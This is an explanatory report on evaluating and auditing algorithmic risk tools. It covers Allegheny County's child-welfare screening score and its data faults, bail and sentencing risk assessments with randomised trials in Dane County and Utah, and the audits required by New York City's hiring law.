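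Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince of Stanford University evaluated the tool's effects in 2019. They compared about 31,000 children reported before the launch with about 34,000 reported between December 2016 and May 2018, adjusting for trends and for differences between the families. The county did not investigate a larger share of the children reported. But among those it investigated, a larger share either had a case opened or were reported again within 60 days, which suggests that staff were choosing better which families to investigate. Children the county did not investigate were reported again about as often as before. The gap in case openings between Black and white children narrowed, partly because the county opened more cases for white children.

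This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes in the county could have affected the results. The county had decided against a randomised trial, mainly for practical reasons. *Better Together* (2025) describes a later field experiment with a similar tool in another county.

A consultancy, Hornby Zeller Associates, studied how staff responded to the tool. In its surveys, nearly three quarters of screeners said they occasionally saw a score that seemed inaccurate, and another 11 per cent said this happened frequently. Some of the scores were wrong, though screeners may also have disagreed with scores from a model that was working as designed.

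### How the live scores went wrong

Just before launch, researchers checked that the county's software ran the model correctly. They had it score people in historical records and compared the results with the research version's scores for the same people. But these records were complete, and staff are still entering information during a call.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, reported that the live database queries had wrongly returned zeros for some inputs, so a parent with several earlier reports could appear in the model's inputs to have none. According to the county's account of its technical problems, programmers had written some queries to search the tables that hold data after processing, but during a call the data were still in temporary tables. The county does not say that this caused the zeros, but a query that searches a table before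 the data reach it would plausibly return them.

The researchers compared the scores that staff saw at the time with the same model's scores on inputs recalculated later from the county's records. They also compared each original input with its recalculated value to see which had been wrong. Their sample of 11,802 reports excluded those that the county had to investigate and those about families already under investigation.

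Most of the displayed scores were equal to the recalculated ones or very close to them. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), an expanded version of the study, examined the reports that should have carried the mandatory flag. Only 10 per cent of these had scores that were wrong by more than five points. However, a one-point error is enough to remove the flag from a report that should score 18, and the fault very often did remove it. Only 41 reports carried a flag they should not have had.

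### Recomputing past scores

An auditor who recomputes old scores has to choose which inputs to use. Suppose a mother has four earlier reports but the live query returns zero, so the tool displays 14 instead of 18. These numbers are invented, but De-Arteaga and colleagues found this kind of fault.

| Inputs the auditor uses | Recomputed score | What the auditor would conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Those the software saved during the call (no earlier reports) | 14 | The score was right |
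| The county's records as they stood on the day of the call (four earlier reports) | 18 | The score was four points too low |
| The county's records today (four earlier reports and two later ones) | 19 | The score was five points too low |

With the saved inputs, the auditor would find nothing wrong, because the software applied the formula correctly to bad data. With today's records, the auditor would mistake new information for errors. De-Arteaga and colleagues ran into this second problem. Some of their mismatches arose because staff had updated the records as a case developed, for instance by naming a different adult as the perpetrator. They thought these updates probably changed the scores less than the false zeros did.

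To separate the two, an auditor needs the displayed score, the inputs behind it, dated copies of the source records and the version of the model in use. The county had only some of this. Allegheny County DHS says the original design saved too few intermediate calculations, so possible errors took a long time to investigate. The software also calculated about 1,000 variables, each with its own script, and assembling six years of past data took almost two weeks of continuous computing. Neither the county nor the researchers could reproduce the fault, so they could not determine what scores it would have produced for calls before the launch.

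The county found other differences between the model that researchers had tested and the system its screeners used. Definitions of mental health diagnoses had changed, so some inputs no longer matched the data used to build the model. In late 2017, short-staffed screeners began sorting reports into piles by apparent seriousness before running the tool. When they ran it a week or two later, some reports in the "likely not serious" pile had high scores. The county said it was "lucky to catch the issue at all" because nobody was monitoring the process. It has since begun tracking how long each report waits for a score.

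The earlier validation figures came from complete historical data, so they don't describe the scores that staff saw while the fault was present. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) reports that the faulty scores continued until December 2017, which covers 13 of the 18 months after the launch that the Stanford researchers studied. The Stanford researchers therefore measured the effects of the tool as the county ran it, as an impact evaluation should, but a correctly working tool might have had larger or smaller effects.

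### Whether staff followed the wrong scores

Staff often did not follow scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, the county investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 per cent of the rest. Investigators then offered services to more than half of the families in the first group, compared with 15 per cent in the second. For reports that should have carried the mandatory flag, the investigation rate was about the same regardless of the score staff saw, even when the removal score was more than 12 points too low.

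This is reassuring for the children involved, but it doesn't mean that staff noticed the errors. A report that should score 18 usually concerns a family with a more worrying history than one that should score 13, so a screener who read the file and ignored the score would investigate the first family more often, even if the tool displayed 13 for both. Staff could still see the correct history in the county's databases, and many had learned the job before the tool existed.

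Staff took some account of the tool. After its launch, the investigation rate for reports that deserved a flag rose from 58 to 71 per cent. Surprisingly, the rate was also high where the fault had hidden the flag. Fogliato and colleagues note that most of these reports still displayed fairly high scores, and suggest that the tool may have made staff pay more attention to family history in general.

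Scores that were too high are more worrying. The county investigated 57 per cent of the mistakenly flagged reports, compared with 66 per cent of all flagged reports, so staff resisted some of the false flags. But Fogliato and colleagues also compared the mistakenly flagged reports with similar unflagged ones, taking account of the month, the screener and the type of allegation. Staff seemed more likely to investigate the flagged reports, and those investigations seemed less likely to lead to services. With only 41 such reports, neither result was statistically clear, but this is the pattern automation bias would produce, and it appears where staff needed a supervisor's approval to override the software.

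The protection staff provided against wrong scores may also weaken over time. Lingwei Cheng's *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* found that less experienced screeners' decisions matched the scores more closely than those of senior colleagues who had worked without the tool. New screeners may simply be using a helpful tool more consistently. But when a score is wrong, a team whose members have always had the tool may be less likely to make the right decision despite the score.

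### Racial disparities with and without the staff

Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues used the county's records to ask what would have happened if the tool had made the decisions alone. In their hypothetical policy, the county investigates every report that scores 15 or more, which staff see labelled as high risk. They used corrected scores, so the faulty scores did not affect this part of the comparison.

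They found that the policy would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the investigation rates for Black and white children, compared with 9 points in the decisions that staff actually made. In April 2022, around the time of publication, the county told the researchers that it used a different dataset and different exclusions for its own analysis. Some identifiers in the original data were wrong. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the whole analysis with the new data in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*.

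| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool, original data | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 |
| Staff with the tool, original data | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9.0 |
| Score alone, original data | 71.0% | 51.0% | 20.0 |
| Staff before the tool, new data | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff with the tool, new data | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
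| Score alone, new data | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The difference between the staff and the score remained in the new data, but the accuracy result reversed. The score alone was more accurate than the staff in the original data (51.0 against 46.5 per cent) and less accurate in the new data (48.4 against 50.4 per cent). The apparent rise in investigations after the launch also disappeared. Researchers who audit case records therefore need the deployer to explain how it stores and counts cases, and they should publish enough detail for others to notice mistakes.

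The accuracy figures were doubtful anyway. The researchers counted a decision to investigate as correct if a judge removed the child within two years or someone reported the family again within two months. An investigation can itself lead to a removal, and nobody knows what would have happened if staff had decided differently. Staff were also not trying to predict these outcomes, as Stapleton and colleagues point out.

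Part of the difference in the gaps could also come from the higher number of investigations under the score. Cheng and colleagues chose 15 as the cut-off partly because it led to about as many investigations as staff had ordered, but this is no longer true in the new data. The score alone would have led to investigations of about 59 per cent of Black and white children, while staff investigated about 47 per cent.

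Fogliato and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the overall investigation rate the same. They found that the gap between reports that involved a Black child and reports that did not was 15 points for the displayed scores alone and 9 points for the decisions of staff using them. This supports the main finding, though the difference is smaller. In some bail courts, by contrast, judges' departures from a risk score have widened racial gaps.

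Because nobody in Allegheny County proposed to let the score decide alone, the more important comparison for families is between staff with the tool and staff without it. In the new data the gap barely changed, from 7.8 points to 7.1, and Fogliato and colleagues also found no effect. But Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2023), in *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, compared changes over time between groups to separate the tool's effect from other trends, and found that it reduced disparities in investigations. The final version, Rittenhouse (2026), also reports smaller gaps in home removals.

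Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped build the tool, so they have an interest in the result. But their method is better suited to measuring the tool's effect than a before-and-after comparison, and the Stanford evaluation also found a narrower racial gap in case openings. On balance, the tool probably did not widen racial gaps and may have reduced them somewhat.

### What staff said about their decisions

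Statistics on overrides don't explain why staff disagreed with a score. To find out, Cheng and colleagues observed and interviewed nine caseworkers and four supervisors at the office in July 2021. Each observation lasted about three hours, and staff described their reasoning as they worked.

In one report, a friend accused a single mother of using drugs and neglecting her four children. The score was 11, which the caseworker considered low. But the report also mentioned serious dental problems, some of the children were young, and one had recently been truant. The caseworker recommended an investigation because of these facts together, and said that one or two of them would not have been enough.

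Another report scored 20, the maximum, because the family had many earlier reports and had used public mental health services more than 50 times. The child was already in custody, so the caseworker saw no use in an investigation. In both cases, the caseworker gave more weight to the circumstances than to the score. *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes* (2023) cites another study of the tool that similarly found that screeners relied more on their understanding of the family's situation than on predicted risk.

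Nine of the 13 staff thought the tool scored families with long public records too high and families who used private services too low. Black families in the county tend to have more recorded contact with public agencies, so adjusting for this would narrow the racial gap even if staff never considered race. Most said they did not base decisions on race, but five caseworkers said they took into account racial bias in who gets reported.

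This is a plausible explanation, but the interviews took place three years after the decisions in the statistical analysis, and by then the county had replaced the tool with a second version. Some of the staff's beliefs about the tool also seem to have been out of date. One caseworker said it did not consider the current allegation, and another said families on welfare scored higher. According to the county, the second version includes information about the allegation, which staff had asked for, and leaves out data on public benefits. Other records could still raise poor families' scores, as one supervisor pointed out. But staff who adjust for a fault the developers have already fixed may make a good score worse. The researchers could discover these beliefs only by asking staff what they thought the tool did.

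### Criticism of the design, and the tool today

In 2023 Marissa Gerchick and colleagues, from the ACLU and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, published a critical audit of the tool. They argued that its developers had made policy choices through technical decisions.

The tool uses the highest score among a family's children. The flag was meant for roughly the top 15 per cent of children by removal score. If siblings' scores were unrelated, a family with three children would have a 39 per cent chance that at least one child reached that level. The real figure is lower because siblings' scores are closely related, but larger families are still more likely to be flagged. There is a case for using the highest score, since one child in danger is reason enough to visit a home. But this is a decision about which families the government should investigate, and a test of predictive accuracy can't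 settle it.

The county says publicly that the score supports staff and does not replace their judgment. The county does not use race as an input, though it accepts that other inputs, such as criminal records, are related to race. It has also changed the design in response to evidence. The second version dropped the model that predicted new reports, partly because Black children are especially over-represented among the families that people report. *Allegheny County DHS Decisions & Policies Regarding Rights, Services and Protections*, a local collection of links, includes an Associated Press report that the Justice Department was scrutinising the tool.

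The county still describes the tool as in use on its website, but it has changed its description of the score. On an older version of its *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page, Allegheny County DHS said the score predicted "future involvement in child welfare". On the current page, it says the score estimates the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years. Allegheny County DHS (2024) was more exact in a May 2024 paper, saying that the tool estimates the chance of safety problems so serious that a judge will order the child's removal. Removal is a court decision, and some children suffer harm that never reaches a judge. A parent who reads only the current page would not learn whether the model was built to predict harm or removal.

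## Risk scores in courts and prisons: the same prediction, different decisions

US courts and prisons use scores much like Allegheny County's. After an arrest, a judge may see an estimate of how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. Sentencing judges, parole boards and prison staff get similar estimates. Researchers have studied the effects of scores more directly here than in most other fields, because several states changed their rules on known dates and some courts agreed to randomised trials.

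### What the scores predict

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which dozens of US jurisdictions use before trial, uses only the defendant's age and eight facts about criminal history. It rates the risk of missing court and the risk of a new arrest from 1 to 6, and flags people at higher risk of a violent offence. Each jurisdiction then applies its own rules to turn these ratings into a recommendation, such as cash bail (money the defendant must deposit to leave jail) or release without payment. Two counties can therefore recommend different things for defendants with identical scores.

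Analysts can validate such a tool only on past defendants who spent some time out of jail, since the others had no opportunity to miss court or be arrested again. This is called the selective labels problem. Judges decide whom to release, and the defendants they keep in jail may differ from the rest in ways the records don't capture.

Even a perfectly accurate risk score would not tell a judge whether bail would reduce a defendant's risk. Suppose two defendants have the same score because each has a 30 per cent chance of a new arrest if released without payment. Cash bail would reduce the first defendant's chance to 10 per cent but leave the second's unchanged. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, point out that a standard risk score describes only what would happen without an intervention, so it cannot identify whom the intervention would help or harm.

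### Kentucky and Virginia

Kentucky was an early test of mandatory risk assessment. A 2011 law required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail and made release without money bail the default for people at low or moderate risk, though judges could depart from it if they gave a reason. Megan Stevenson's 2018 article *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* examined more than a million criminal cases from before and after the change.

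Judges changed the kind of bail they set, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly. The change faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and new arrests also increased somewhat. Stevenson found no effect on racial gaps in detention once she allowed for different trends across the state. The same law also reduced some drug penalties, so a before-and-after comparison can't show that the scores caused every change. But the other reforms seem unlikely to have hidden a large and lasting effect on bail.

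Although the overall effect was small, recommendations did influence some judges' decisions. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compares cases in which bail judges received recommendations with cases in which they did not. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 per cent. Albright suggests that a recommendation changes the repercussions of a decision for the judge. If a released person commits a crime, a judge who went against the software's advice may expect more criticism than one who followed it. If so, a judge might follow a recommendation without finding the prediction any more convincing.

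Virginia introduced risk scores at sentencing in the early 2000s, partly to steer low-risk people convicted of drug and property crimes away from prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied felony sentences and found that judges responded to the scores but also departed from the recommendations in systematic ways. The policy did not detectably improve public safety or reduce imprisonment. A 2019 version of the study reported that people with higher scores received longer sentences and people with lower scores received shorter ones. Judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

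Judges depart from risk scores partly because of how they treat young defendants. Youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending, so it raises the score, but judges have long treated it as a reason for mercy because they consider young people less to blame. A judge who gives a 19-year-old a short sentence despite a high score may fully accept the prediction. An analyst who counted every such departure as a mistake would assume that judges care only about preventing crime.

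*Judging Risk*, which combines Virginia sentencing data with a survey of judges, found that use of the scores was "highly variable" and that judges were divided in their attitudes to them. Two people with the same score and similar offences could therefore receive different sentences depending on the judge. Supporters had hoped the tool would reduce this kind of inconsistency.

### The Dane County trial

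Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the PSA in a randomised trial with Harvard's Access to Justice Lab. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the county provided the PSA report at a randomly chosen half of first court hearings, where a court commissioner decides between cash bail and a signature bond, which requires no payment. The prosecution and defence also saw the report when it was available. The researchers followed the cases for two years.

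Random selection makes the two groups alike on average, including in ways that nobody recorded. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) explains that random selection also avoids much of the selective labels problem. For example, commissioners might hold 1,000 hearings with the report and 1,000 without it, and release 750 people without payment in each group. Of those released, 130 go on to commit an offence in the group with the report, and 150 in the group without it. Because the groups are alike, each should contain about the same number of people who would offend if released. The commissioners with the report must therefore have required bail from about 20 more of these people, even though nobody knows who they are. They also released 20 more people who would not offend, 620 rather than 600. The report has prevented about 40 mistakes in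 total, counting a mistake as releasing someone who would offend or requiring bail from someone who would not.

In the real trial, this calculation showed no significant improvement. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 first arrests, about 40 per cent of the cases enrolled. Commissioners agreed with the PSA's recommendation 69.9 per cent of the time when they did not see it and 75.5 per cent when they did. They required cash bail in about a quarter of cases either way, so the report mainly changed who had to pay. An earlier analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found tentative signs that the report made commissioners more lenient towards women and stricter with men rated as risky.

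*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) gave the county the final results in January 2024. The effect on decisions was modest overall and clearer among people rated 5 out of 6 for new crime. Commissioners gave 45 per cent of them a signature bond when the PSA report was available, compared with 58 per cent when it wasn't. Most of the difference was in bail of $500 or less. But 28 per cent of people in the group with the report committed a new offence, compared with 27 per cent in the group without it, and the researchers found no significant change in missed hearings, days in jail or racial fairness.

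Griffin and colleagues conclude that the tool "simply had no effect" on these outcomes, which is a little too strong. The interim figures imply that the trial enrolled about 4,700 cases, so the margin of error on the one-point difference in new offences is about 2.5 points in either direction. The results therefore rule out a large reduction in crime, but not a small reduction or a small increase. The same commissioners also handled both groups. If they learned from the reports which facts matter in the PSA, they may have applied that knowledge at hearings without a report, which would make the PSA's effect look smaller.

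The researchers offer two explanations for the result but aren't certain of either. One is that the PSA did not predict well in Dane County. Among people who spent at least a day out of jail before trial, those with high scores missed court only modestly more often than those with low scores. Local validation could have found this without an experiment.

The other explanation is that bail makes little difference to what people do. Griffin and colleagues estimate that only about 5 per cent of those arrested would behave differently depending on the type of bail. If that is right, and the report changed about 6 in every 100 decisions, it would have affected new offences in only about 3 cases in 1,000. Even a very accurate score could then have done little to reduce crime, because the bail decision itself has little effect on it. No validation study would reveal this, since validation takes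 the judge's decisions as given.

### The same score in Utah

In June 2026 Imai and colleagues published results from a sister trial of 9,855 cases in four Utah counties. Judges there make the first decision alone and without a hearing, so the defendant has no chance to speak. They use a file containing the charges, a short sworn statement from the police and any criminal history they look up. The percentages below are calculated from the case counts in the two trials.

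| Place and recommendation | Cash bail when the PSA was withheld | Cash bail when the PSA was shown |
|---|---|---|
| Dane County, PSA recommended release | 15% | 11% |
| Dane County, PSA recommended cash bail | 43% | 52% |
| Utah, PSA recommended release | 80% | 72% |
| Utah, PSA did not recommend release | 85% | 84% |

The PSA's recommendations were harsher than the commissioners' decisions in Dane County and far more lenient than the judges' decisions in Utah. Recommending release reduced the use of cash bail in both places, but a Utah defendant recommended for release was still more likely to face cash bail than a Dane County defendant recommended for bail. The two places have different defendants and different rules for turning scores into recommendations, so this isn't a comparison of identical people. Even so, one can clearly predict very little about what will happen to a defendant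 from the PSA's scores without knowing which court is using them.

Imai and colleagues also found that whether the PSA improved decisions in Utah depends on how one weighs the harms. The more harmful one considers cash bail to be for defendants, the better the decisions made with the PSA look, because judges who saw it required bail less often. How to weigh these harms is a moral and political judgement, and an experiment can only show whether the PSA improves decisions under a given weighting.

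*Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026), a review of research across several disciplines, concludes that risk-scoring tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Courts not yet studied may well get different results, since each trial of these tools covers particular judges and local rules.

### A disputed answer in one prisoner's assessment

A trial measures average effects, so it can also miss a mistake about a single person. New York's parole board turned down Glenn Rodríguez in 2016 despite his nearly perfect record of rehabilitation. In *The New York Times* the following year, the legal scholar Rebecca Wexler attributed the refusal to a high score from COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment that covers a person's criminal history, behaviour and circumstances.

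Staff fill in some of the answers on a COMPAS form. Rodríguez said the answer about his disciplinary record in prison was wrong. He could not show how much that answer had affected his score because the company that makes COMPAS treats the weight of each answer as a trade secret. He compared his form with those of other prisoners to estimate the effect, but he couldn't persuade anyone to correct the answer. In 2017 he went back to the board with the same score, and this time it released him.

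New York had already validated COMPAS. A 2012 state study of about 16,000 people on probation reported an area under the curve of 0.71, a fair result for this kind of tool. Analysts in such studies compare scores with later arrests, but they don't normally check the prison file to see whether the answers on each form were true. A study of parole rather than probation would have had the same limitation.

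A few wrong answers would not noticeably change the result either. If mistakes had made the scores of 1 person in 100 completely random, the area under the curve would have fallen only from about 0.710 to 0.706. The study would still have reported 0.71, even though 160 people had meaningless scores. To find them, an auditor would have to compare a sample of completed forms with the source records and recalculate the scores, which would require the formula or the company's help in running it.

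In its second decision, the parole board released Rodríguez despite his high score, so the commissioners were evidently able to disregard it. But by then he had spent most of another year in prison, and the disputed answer remained in his file.

### Yearly checks of the federal prison tool

The US federal prison system must by law keep checking PATTERN, a tool that estimates the chance that a prisoner will reoffend within three years of release. Under the First Step Act of 2018, federal prisoners can earn time credits by taking part in approved programmes, and those whom PATTERN rates as minimum or low risk can generally use the credits to leave prison earlier. A change of one risk category can therefore affect a person's release date.

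The law requires the Justice Department to revalidate PATTERN every year, and its research agency, the National Institute of Justice, publishes the results. The reviews have found that the tool ranks prisoners reasonably well, with areas under the curve above 0.7. But the 2021 review also found that PATTERN overestimated the risk of general reoffending for many Black, Hispanic and Asian prisoners. NPR reported in January 2022 that errors had put about 14,000 people in the wrong risk category. The department introduced a corrected version that year, but the 2022 and 2023 reviews still found racial differences in how well predictions matched outcomes.

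Repeated validation is worth doing because faults of this kind affect large groups and would be very hard to recognise in one prisoner's file. But the reviews mainly cover the formula rather than whether prison staff assess people on time and keep the underlying records up to date.

In a March 2023 report, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Bureau of Prisons lacked complete and accurate data to establish whether staff had carried out risk and needs assessments within the required time. The finding doesn't show how many assessments were late. But delay can matter a great deal to a prisoner who has finished a programme and would now move from medium to low risk, because he may be unable to use credits he has already earned until staff reassess him. A revalidation would not count his outdated score as an error, because it was correct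 when staff calculated it.

### Whether people can correct the software

Governments usually answer concerns about such tools by promising that a person will make the final decision. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 laws, proposals and official guidance documents that require or recommend this. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the European Union's data protection law does. Stricter policies require more than a person's formal approval. Washington State, for example, allows some government uses of face recognition only if high-impact decisions receive "meaningful human review".

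Green argues that all of these policies assume people can recognise when an algorithm is wrong, and that most research suggests they can't reliably. If he is right, requiring human oversight makes a faulty tool seem safe enough to adopt. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who was supposed to catch the error.

A human check can fail because officials accept bad advice, which is automation bias, or because they reject good advice. Studies of courts mostly concern the second failure, since judges often ignore scores. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) compared judges' overrides in bail cases in a US city with what the algorithm would have decided. When they overrode the algorithm, 90 per cent of the judges did worse than it, and most of these overrides were no better than random.

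The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to overreact less to striking events. Some judges therefore have the ability that Green doubts, but a rule that gives every judge the same power to override the algorithm will mostly give it to judges who use it badly. The comparison also scores judges on whether defendants misbehaved before trial, so a judge who was lenient to young people on principle, like those in Virginia, would look inaccurate.

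Dane County offers stronger evidence in favour of human judgement. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimated what would have happened if the court had simply followed the PSA. They could calculate only a range of possible results, because nobody knows how people who had to post bail would have behaved without it. Even so, the PSA alone would have required cash bail from substantially more people who would not have offended. Llama 3, a much weaker language model than those available in 2026, was also harsher than the commissioners when given the same facts. The commissioners therefore spared some people unnecessary bail when they disagreed with the PSA, although they did no better with its advice than without it.

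Like the better bail judges, the Allegheny County caseworkers who discounted wrongly low scores seem to have used information the tool didn't have. This suggests people can correct a tool when they have information it lacks and time to consider it. A Utah judge who sees only a brief police statement and a criminal record has much less information. A parole commissioner who sees a high score but doesn't know which answers produced it will also struggle to spot an error.

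Green's evidence is a good reason not to assume that human oversight works, but it doesn't show that oversight always fails. His proposed remedy would still let an agency adopt an algorithm if it first published evidence that the tool suits the decision and that staff can oversee it as intended, and then won public approval. An agency could gather the evidence on oversight by testing its own staff, or by recording their overrides and comparing them with later outcomes.

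Dane County went further than most by running a trial, but it would not have met this standard. *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019) announced that the county would provide the PSA for every eligible defendant in custody from 3 January 2020. The final results came four years later and showed no benefit.

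## New York City's hiring law: a compulsory independent audit that does not examine hiring decisions

Dane County chose to take part in its trial, but since July 2023 employers in New York City have had to obtain an independent audit before using certain tools to screen people for jobs or promotions. The city was the first jurisdiction in the world to require such audits of commercial algorithms, according to Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024). The auditor compares how often a tool favours people of each sex and race, but does not have to look at what recruiters do with its output.

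### Which tools and auditors qualify

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to software that uses statistics or machine learning to score, rank, classify or recommend people, if the output substantially assists or replaces human judgement. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, defines this condition narrowly in its rules. It is met only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other single criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers can therefore use the same software while only one needs an audit, because the other gives slightly more weight to work experience than to the score.

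The auditor must not have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. But the city doesn't approve auditors, and a vendor may arrange the audit of its own product, according to DCWP's FAQ on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023).

Employers must renew the audit every year and publish a summary on their websites. The summary gives the source of the data, the number of applicants and the results for each group. At least ten business days before using the tool, employers must tell applicants who live in the city that they will use it and what qualities it will assess. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

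### How the impact ratio works

The auditor first works out each group's selection rate, which is the number of people selected divided by the number who applied. The impact ratio compares this with the rate for the most selected group:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and a tool recommends 40 of the men and 30 of the women. The women's impact ratio is 0.30/0.40, or 0.75. Recruiters then interview 20 of the recommended men and 5 of the recommended women. At another company with the same recommendations, and therefore the same impact ratio, recruiters might interview equal numbers of men and women.

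| Stage | Men, out of 100 | Women, out of 100 | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool recommends | 40 | 30 | 0.75 |
| Recruiters at the first company interview | 20 | 5 | 0.25 |
| Recruiters at the second company interview | 20 | 20 | 1.00 |

An auditor who counts the tool's recommendations will report 0.75 for both companies. Their published summaries would be identical, even though one company's recruiters made the disparity much worse and the other's removed it.

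The rules are vague about which stage to count. Their example of a selection rate uses applicants who got an interview after the employer had used a tool, so an auditor could defend reporting 0.25 for the first company. Cen and Alur also note that the rules leave open whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole decision process. But a reader couldn't tell from 0.25 alone how much of the gap came from the software and how much from the recruiters. The reader would need both figures for that, and the law requires only one.

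US enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a practice disadvantages a group. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, not the legal test for discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, and DCWP says the law doesn't require employers to take any specific action after a bad result, though they must still obey anti-discrimination laws.

For tools that give scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median for the whole sample. Few employers use the median as their cutoff for choosing applicants. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio of the women's share to the men's is 1. But if the 20 highest scores belong to 15 men and 5 women, the ratio for an employer who interviews only those 20 people is 0.33.

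### Other employers' data and invented applicants

A single employer may have too few applicants for a reliable comparison, so the rules allow auditors to pool data from several employers that use the same tool. An employer can rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. The rules set no minimum amount of data an employer must contribute, and DCWP says the employers need not be hiring for the same kind of job.

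The hypothetical figures below show how a small employer's result can disappear.

| Data | Men recommended | Women recommended | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine large employers | 3,600 of 9,000 | 3,420 of 9,000 | 0.95 |
| One small employer | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.50 |
| All ten together | 3,640 of 9,100 | 3,440 of 9,100 | 0.95 |

The small employer could lawfully publish a ratio of 0.95, although the tool recommends its female applicants half as often as its male ones. Pooling can also create a disparity that doesn't exist at any individual employer. Suppose the tool recommends half of one firm's applicants (800 men and 200 women) and a tenth of another's (200 men and 800 women). The ratio is 1 at each firm but 0.43 in the pooled data, because most of the women applied to the firm where the tool recommends a smaller share of applicants.

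Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected the 116 audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They often couldn't tell how much of an employer's own data an audit contained. For example, reports that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted about tools from the vendor HireVue seemed to include results from the same analyses. The reports may have used data pooled from several employers, which the law allows, but a pooled report would not show a JetBlue applicant how the tool treated JetBlue's applicants.

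When there is too little real data for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data instead. DCWP has not defined statistical significance or set any standard for the test data, though the published summary must include the data's source. About 16 per cent of the audit reports that Gerchick and colleagues studied used test data. Some auditors generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores give every group about the same chance of beating the median, so in a large sample the impact ratio will be close to 1 even if the real tool rejects every woman.

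Real data are also incomplete, because many applicants don't state their sex or race and DCWP forbids auditors to infer it. Suppose the tool in the first example also assessed 50 people of unknown sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's ratio would be 0.50 instead of 0.75. If it recommended all 50, women would be selected at a higher rate than men.

Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits and found that 70 per cent of the ratios could fall below 0.8. That figure assumes an unlikely extreme, in which the missing applicants all belong to one group. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the share fell to 28 per cent.

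### What silence means

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes each. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13.

These numbers can't be turned into a compliance rate, because employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. If only those 18 employers used tools that the law covers, all of them had published the required audit. If half of the 391 did, only about 9 per cent of them had. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has broken the law.

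They list seven possible explanations for a missing audit or notice. The employer may not use such a tool, may not know about the law, may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have kept a completed audit private, sent its notice by email, or put the documents where nobody could find them. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One employer said it had stopped using these tools for New York jobs but still used them elsewhere.

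An employer with a poor result has reason to keep it private, because publishing a ratio below 0.8 could help someone bring a discrimination case, which might cost far more than the fine. In a companion study, auditors said that some clients had paid for audits of covered tools and then declined to post the results. Wright and colleagues also know of an employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.8, though that employer may have stopped using the tool.

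The published results could therefore be better than is typical. Only 9 of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues examined were below 0.8, while Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53 per cent of their audits. These findings may be consistent, because a complete audit of a tool that selects applicants contains 23 ratios, for sex, race and their combinations. If each ratio had a 9 in 386 chance of falling below 0.8, independently of the others, about 42 per cent of audits would contain at least one below 0.8.

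Some of these low ratios mean little because the groups are so small. In the example audit in the city's rules, the lowest ratio is 0.789, for Native American women. The tool selected 7 of the 17, and one more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90. For this reason, auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2 per cent of the data, but applicants from the smallest groups then often learn nothing about how a tool treats them.

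### One problem or seventeen

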